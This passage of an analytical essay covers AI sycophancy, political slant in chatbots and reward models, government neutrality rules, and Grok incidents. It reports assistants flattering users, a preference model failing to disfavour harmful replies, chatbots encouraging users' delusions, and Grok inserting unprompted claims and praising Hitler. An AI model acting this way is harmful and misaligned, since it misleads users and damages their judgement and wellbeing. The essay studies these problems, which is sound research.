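The study includes a test of whether a preference model, or reward model, favours such answers. The researchers used Claude to write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a harmful reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness picked the best from samples of various sizes. On these prompts, picking from more replies barely changed the share of harmful ones chosen, although a grader that always avoided harmful replies could have reduced it. The prompts were artificial, so the test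 does not show how often the preference model would choose badly in ordinary use.

All these figures depend on a Claude model's ratings of the conversations. Its ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case rated as severe would still meet that standard. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe distortion of beliefs, those errors would make up about two thirds of the reported cases. The figures could also be too low, because the screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who were harmed may never have returned to say so.

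Anthropic was studying its own product, so its researchers had data that outsiders can't obtain, but the company also had an interest in the result. It still published the unwelcome finding that potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of conversation that people chose to rate had changed. They published their grading instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants.

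### Effects over several weeks

The effect of a single conversation may fade by the next day or grow with repetition. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed a representative US sample for three weeks. The flattering assistant immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they associate with close friends and family. After three weeks, its users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions.

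This is better evidence about lasting effects than Cheng's experiments, but it is not fully independent of them because Cheng and Lee were also part of this team. Lower satisfaction could mean that people's relationships got worse, or that their friends seemed less attentive compared with an assistant that always took their side. Either could harm a friendship, but only the friends could say whether the relationship itself had changed. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people drift apart.

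When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose among response styles, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

Another experiment found much less harm. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long test of an AI system that sought a personal relationship with its users. The system had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health, and personalising it made no difference. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. The system did improve people's mood during conversations, but this benefit shrank from session to session while their attachment persisted.

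The two results can both be right because the experiments measured different things, and a system can encourage a relationship with its user without endorsing everything the user does. An average effect of zero can also include some people who benefited and others who were harmed. In the month-long experiment, participants who had emotional conversations ended with somewhat worse emotional health than the others, a difference that did not appear after a single session.

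Following an assistant's advice may also not help much. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from an assistant, but their well-being didn't improve. They also cite press reports of much worse outcomes, in which users spent days or weeks building a delusion with a chatbot's encouragement, and some ended up in hospital or jail. These reports show that severe harm can accompany heavy use, but not how often the chatbot caused it, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

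### Whether people want flattery when they recognise it

In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might stop preferring flattery if they noticed it, as they might turn against a friend whose compliments proved insincere, but their experiments did not test this. Participants rarely seem to have noticed. In their written comments, 7 per cent of those who had talked to the approving chatbot called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8 per cent who said so of the disapproving one. People who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly influenced by its approval.

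The public reaction to GPT‑4o's April 2025 update suggests that many users dislike obvious flattery. But Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained again when ChatGPT became colder. People may want warmth and still object to praise they can't believe.

Someone who mistakes automatic approval for an impartial assessment is not getting what they think they chose. Consumer sovereignty assumes that buyers know what they are buying, so even people who think a model should serve what its users choose have a reason to discount this user's preference. The case is different for someone who wants company after a quarrel and knows that the assistant will take their side. Ibrahim's participants may have been closer to this case, since they liked feeling understood and did not think the advice was better. A developer could respect a preference for comfort by offering it openly, without presenting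 it as a judgement of who was right.

A later opinion does not always deserve more weight either. The users who went on believing in conspiracies had more time to reflect but no better information. Regret can also mislead, since a person may regret an honest message to a former partner only because the reply was unkind. Considered preference, as defined at the start, requires both reflection and better information, and none of these studies measured it directly. They compared immediate ratings with intentions, satisfaction or expressed regret, and none of these measures can establish which of a person's conflicting preferences is the "real" one.

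### A trial that would settle more

A better trial would recruit adults who face a real decision or dispute, in several countries and languages, and randomly assign them to one of four groups. One group would use a warm assistant that approves of whatever they plan. Another would use an equally warm assistant that assesses the plan on its merits, and a third would use one that helps people set out their thoughts but gives no verdict. The fourth group would have no assistant. Comparing the two warm assistants would separate the effect of approval from that of tone, and comparing them with the other two groups would show whether approval raises people's certainty or criticism lowers it.

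Before the trial began, independent advisers would assess each case without knowing which group the person would join. They would check the figures in a business plan, or hear both sides of a dispute if the other person agreed to take part. Participants would rate the advice on the day they received it. After three months, the researchers would record what had happened, including money lost, apologies made and the other person's view of the relationship. Participants would then rate the advice twice more, before and after seeing the independent assessment and the answer another assistant would have given. By comparing these last two ratings, the researchers could separate the effect of the new information from the effect of time.

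| What happens in the group that received approval | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| They still prefer their assistant after seeing the assessment, and fare as well as the others | Serving momentary preferences did little harm in these cases |
| They prefer it until they see the assessment | Their preference depended on missing information |
| They still prefer it after seeing the assessment, but have lost more money or more friends | Their considered preference conflicts with their well-being |

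In the last case, the developer could not decide what to do by collecting more data. Someone who cares about considered preferences would give these people the approving assistant, while someone who aims at well-being would not. Someone who puts honesty first would object if the approval included anything false.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual significance level, researchers need about 15.7 / d² people in each. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, that is 1,570 people per group. If a quarter drop out, researchers would need to recruit about 2,100 per group, or 8,400 for all four groups. They would also have to exclude people who are in crisis or about to make irreversible decisions, because giving them automatic approval could do serious damage.

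We would learn little about the rarest harms even from a trial of this size. If an approving assistant caused a severe delusion in 1 user in 10,000, a group of 2,100 would have about an 81 per cent chance of containing no cases. To find those cases, companies would have to search their own records, as Anthropic did, and then ask the users involved, with their consent, what happened after the conversation ended.

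## Who settles what is true on contested questions

People who put truth and honesty first hope to avoid choosing between users' values, but this works only if someone can establish the truth without relying on their own values. Two accountants checking the sums in a founder's cost table will get the same total, but two political advisers assessing an assistant's answer about the death penalty may not agree on anything and may accuse each other of bias.

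### Four kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | A reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Have American courts sentenced innocent people to death? | Yes, with documented cases |
| Uncertain fact | Does the death penalty deter murder? | The studies don't show whether it does |
| Fact that one political side disputes | Are people the main cause of recent global warming? | Yes, with the evidence and a reply to the objections |
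| Value judgement | Is execution a just punishment for murder? | The main arguments on each side |

Research has not settled whether the death penalty deters murder. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether it raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. But the evidence on global warming is strong, and the disagreement about it is mostly political. If an assistant treated every claim that a party denies as an open question, a party could change the assistant's answers by denying more claims.

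Raters are not well suited to sorting questions into these kinds. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that people confuse moral claims with factual ones and think politically convenient claims are more likely to be true. Most political requests also combine several kinds of question. Someone who asks whether to abolish the death penalty needs facts about wrongful convictions and deterrence, and then has to decide how much each matters. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, makes this point in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026).

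### How values enter a factual answer

Values affect which evidence an answer includes. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an Alibaba model's answer that called for ending the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or possible deterrence. An assistant could slant an answer either way using only true statements, by describing every wrongful conviction and no murder by a released prisoner, or the reverse. Wording can also slant an answer. "Undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" can refer to the same person, but few readers would consider them equally neutral.

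Someone also has to decide what to measure. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, cites an algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate extra care, which gave Black patients much less than equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Hospitals had been spending less on Black patients with the same needs, so even an accurate prediction of cost would understate how much care they needed.

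How much proof to require is the hardest of these choices to avoid. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist needs stronger evidence to declare that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to declare that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

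Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that a chemical used in a factory is harmless. How high p must be before an assistant calls the chemical harmless depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. The threshold is H / (H + D), where H is the harm from wrongly calling it harmless and D is the harm from wrongly calling it dangerous. Someone who thinks poisoning workers is nine times as bad as closing the factory needlessly will want p to be above 90 per cent, while someone with the opposite weights will accept anything above 10 per cent. If p is 70 per cent, the two will want the assistant to give opposite answers, although they agree about the evidence.

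The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let other people decide what to do. An assistant can often do this, and it is good advice for a single, well-studied claim. Rudner had already objected that anyone who reports 70 per cent has accepted that 70 per cent is the right figure. Heather Douglas strengthened that objection in 2000 with the example of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. Any probability calculated from the slides already depends on that choice.

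In Douglas's view, values can help scientists decide how much evidence to require, but wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it, so scientists may not believe whatever suits their politics. Her argument therefore doesn't justify an assistant telling a founder that incorrect costs are correct.

### Reward models trained on true and false statements

Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models expressed more liberal opinions after training on human feedback. That training rewarded helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so any of the three could have caused the shift. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) isolated truthfulness by training reward models only to score true statements above false ones.

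They used four sets of data: claims about people, places and things based on Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out falsehoods, and 4,000 simple true and false statements that GPT‑4 and Gemini had written. They trained models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each set. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT‑3.5 had written to be similar in style and length.

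The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strongest on labour unions, but the models favoured the right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty.

Political content in the training data probably doesn't explain this. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and removed it before training. Style is another possible explanation. If "not" appears more often in both false statements and right-leaning ones, for example, a model could learn to penalise the word. To check, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. On the statements written by GPT‑4 and Gemini, it showed the same lean as the larger models, so style may well explain that case. On the other three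 datasets, its results had no clear relation to those of the larger models.

If left-leaning statements are more often true, that could explain part of the lean on climate change, but support for unions depends largely on values, and science questions contain little that would favour it. The base models may instead have learned from the internet which political views tend to appear alongside careful factual writing, and training on truth may then have strengthened that link. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. They also warn that statements written by a language model can be biased, so GPT‑3.5 may have put one side's case more naturally. The models were small, and a reward model's score for a slogan doesn't show what an assistant would say in a conversation. Still, a developer who trains a model on plain facts can't assume that it will be politically neutral.

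### What tests of political slant measure

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, asked people to judge the slant of models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, Harrison reports. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

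Readers can't always tell a slanted answer from an accurate one they dislike. Kazeev and Phan note that people in rich countries tend to underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. The correct figures might look like propaganda to such readers. Hall accepts that an answer users consider neutral may be false, and says that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant.

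In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The percentages come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

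| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, 7 points to the left, if we subtract the right-only answers from the left-only ones. But Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually gave only one, sometimes the left and sometimes the right. A user who asks Grok a single question is therefore likely to get a one-sided answer, even though its answers nearly balance overall. The 30-word limit left little room for two arguments, so the test partly shows which side a model drops when space is short.

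AI companies have published their own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which set the aim of keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. The test had about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from emotionally charged conservative to emotionally charged liberal. An AI grader looked for five faults, listed in Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*: dismissing the user's view, escalating their rhetoric, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT‑5 scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than GPT‑4o and o3. The Decoder reported that strongly liberal wording drew more biased answers than strongly conservative wording, though the gap appeared smaller in GPT‑5.

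OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies show political bias, but that figure covers replies on every subject. If 1 reply in 100 concerned politics, almost 1 per cent of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its test uses paired requests, such as one to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and another to argue that the law weakens it (eWeek, *Anthropic*). A model loses marks if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Fortune (2025) reports scores of 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT‑5 and 66 for Llama 4.

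A model can do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's, because writing a good essay for either side on request is a different skill from presenting both sides unprompted. Equal quality is a sensible standard for arguments about a health law, but much less sensible for a pair of requests to argue that vaccines do and don't cause autism, because an honest model should make a stronger case for one side.

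Both companies used AI graders, which may also be biased. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT‑5, as a second grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but didn't do what the user asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports separate tests in which models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified far-left content 19.2 per cent of the time and far-right content 2.0 per cent of the time.

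These tests also depend on what counts as the political middle. OpenAI drew its questions partly from American party platforms, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*. The Post classed GPT‑5.5's support for single-payer healthcare, in which the government insures everyone, as left-leaning, but in Canada the major parties all support public health insurance. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports.

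### Governments as judges of neutrality

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

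In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires vendors to supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for bias tests, for the standing instructions that tell a model how to handle incomplete or contradictory evidence, and for any changes made to comply with foreign law. They can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not define an ideological judgement or set an acceptable level of slant. It does not regulate what companies sell to the public, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

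The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as a prohibited dogma and would have let the government test models without revealing its benchmarks, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The firm warned that the government might treat a company's tests for racial bias, which some states increasingly require, as prohibited ideology. Another law firm, Jenner & Block, said the June draft was stricter because it required contractors to ensure compliance, not just make commercial efforts to comply. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, replied that perfect accuracy is impossible for systems that generate probable text, as reported in 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

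The final clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, drops the list of principles. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that critics were relieved but still worried. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies they disliked. She had some reason to worry, since 商傳媒 reported that Trump had called Anthropic a "woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and had temporarily ordered agencies to stop using them.

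The order remains in force elsewhere in the government. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying it. On 20 October, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract terms that allow a contractor 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect output.

Supporters of the order have a fair point that a government shouldn't pay for a tool with hidden political instructions, and the disclosure rules address this without having to define neutrality. The ban on dogmas is harder to defend. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling" and said that models should strive for the truth. Smith replies that an order takes a political side when it treats efforts to reduce discrimination as ideology and its own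 assumptions as objective. The case of the hospital algorithm supports her view, because leaving the algorithm alone would have been a choice about whose needs to count.

China's rules go further. Since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the public there have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites subversion of state power. Providers are also expected to make answers more accurate. Under a technical standard from 2024, they should test their models on one set of questions that the models should refuse and another that they should answer, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a provider can't comply by refusing to discuss politics altogether. A company that rejects China's rules can't legally offer its service to the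 Chinese public, whereas an American company that rejects the White House's principles loses federal customers.

Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to leave something out from laws that require it to assert something false. The European "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about themselves removed, is the first kind. They think a developer can comply with such laws honestly by reading them narrowly and telling users, where the law allows, that the model has left something out. If a law compels false statements, the developer has to obey it or leave the market. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't help when the developer and the government disagree about which statements are false.

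### Grok and the aim of seeking truth

When Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, he said it would build a "maximum truth-seeking" AI. In June 2025 a user asked its model, Grok, whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk called the answer "objectively false" and said it repeated the established media. Published counts of extremist killings generally supported the answer on deaths, though totals depend on which attacks a researcher classifies as political. Better records could settle much of this dispute, but Musk had the power to change the model whether or not it was settled.

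Other incidents show how far a developer's instructions can shift a model that is supposed to follow the evidence. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them. In July, after xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok praised Hitler, and the company apologised and removed the instruction. The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said it had changed the instructions to stop this.

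The evidence doesn't clearly support either the left-wing or the right-wing critics of Grok's politics. Americans in Hall's study saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. In the Post's later test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. The Decoder notes that Grok's answer on transgender rights matched Musk's public position and suspects that someone deliberately adjusted it, though the match alone doesn't prove that.

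### Whether an assistant can be neutral

People who think neutrality is impossible point out that every answer includes some considerations and omits others. Even giving both sides equal space is a choice. An assistant that gave slavery's defenders and opponents equal space would have seemed balanced to many Americans in 1850. Hall warns that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo. He advises companies to decide which values they will not compromise on and where they are willing to be neutral.

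This argument rules out perfect neutrality, but one model can still be usefully more neutral than another. GPT‑5.5 gave both sides in 17 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 93 per cent, so a user who wanted to hear both would have reason to prefer Gemini. Defenders of approximate neutrality can also point to the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. Someone passes if they can state an opposing view so well that readers take them for one of its supporters. Anthropic instructs Claude to meet this standard when a user asks it to explain a view. The test works well for value judgements because nobody has to say which side is right. In a factual dispute, such as the one over climate change, the assistant should explain why some people reject the evidence and then say that they are mistaken.

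Others would leave disputed questions to the user. Hall, in *AI’s Political Architecture*, observes that technology executives now decide their models' politics by default, and that competition between models with different, informed views could be healthier because no single company would impose its values on everyone. But he worries that people would choose models that tell them what they already believe. The danger is greatest for people who know least about an issue, because they can't tell a different emphasis from a false claim.

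A more limited version of this view avoids much of the problem by letting users decide how much each kind of mistake matters. With the factory chemical, the assistant would report the 70 per cent, explain how researchers had counted borderline cases, and ask what the user needed to decide. A worker choosing whether to wear a mask and an owner choosing whether to close the factory could act differently on the same figures. The assistant would still have to choose its sources, and many users want a plain answer.

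### What better evidence could settle

Researchers could investigate why Fulay and colleagues' models leaned left by training the same models with the labels "true" and "false" randomly shuffled. If the lean remained, learning to recognise truth could not be its cause. Researchers could also separate the checkable claims in the political statements from the values, and test whether the lean follows accuracy.

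Better experiments could also show how balanced answers affect what people know. Jillian Fisher, a University of Washington researcher, found that people of either party tended to adopt a model's bias after just a few interactions, The Western Journal reports. A study could give some people a two-sided answer on climate change and others a direct one, then test their knowledge of the evidence a month later. If the two-sided answer left people less informed, developers would have a strong reason to stop giving such answers on settled facts. If the GSA published its tests for ideological content, outsiders could check whether they flag one party's views more often than the other's.

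A convincing study of deterrence would change the debate about the death penalty without ending it. Some opponents would reject execution even if it saved lives, and some supporters would favour it even if it deterred no one, because they think murderers deserve it. Evidence also can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one poisoning, or whether an assistant should place the political centre where American voters do.
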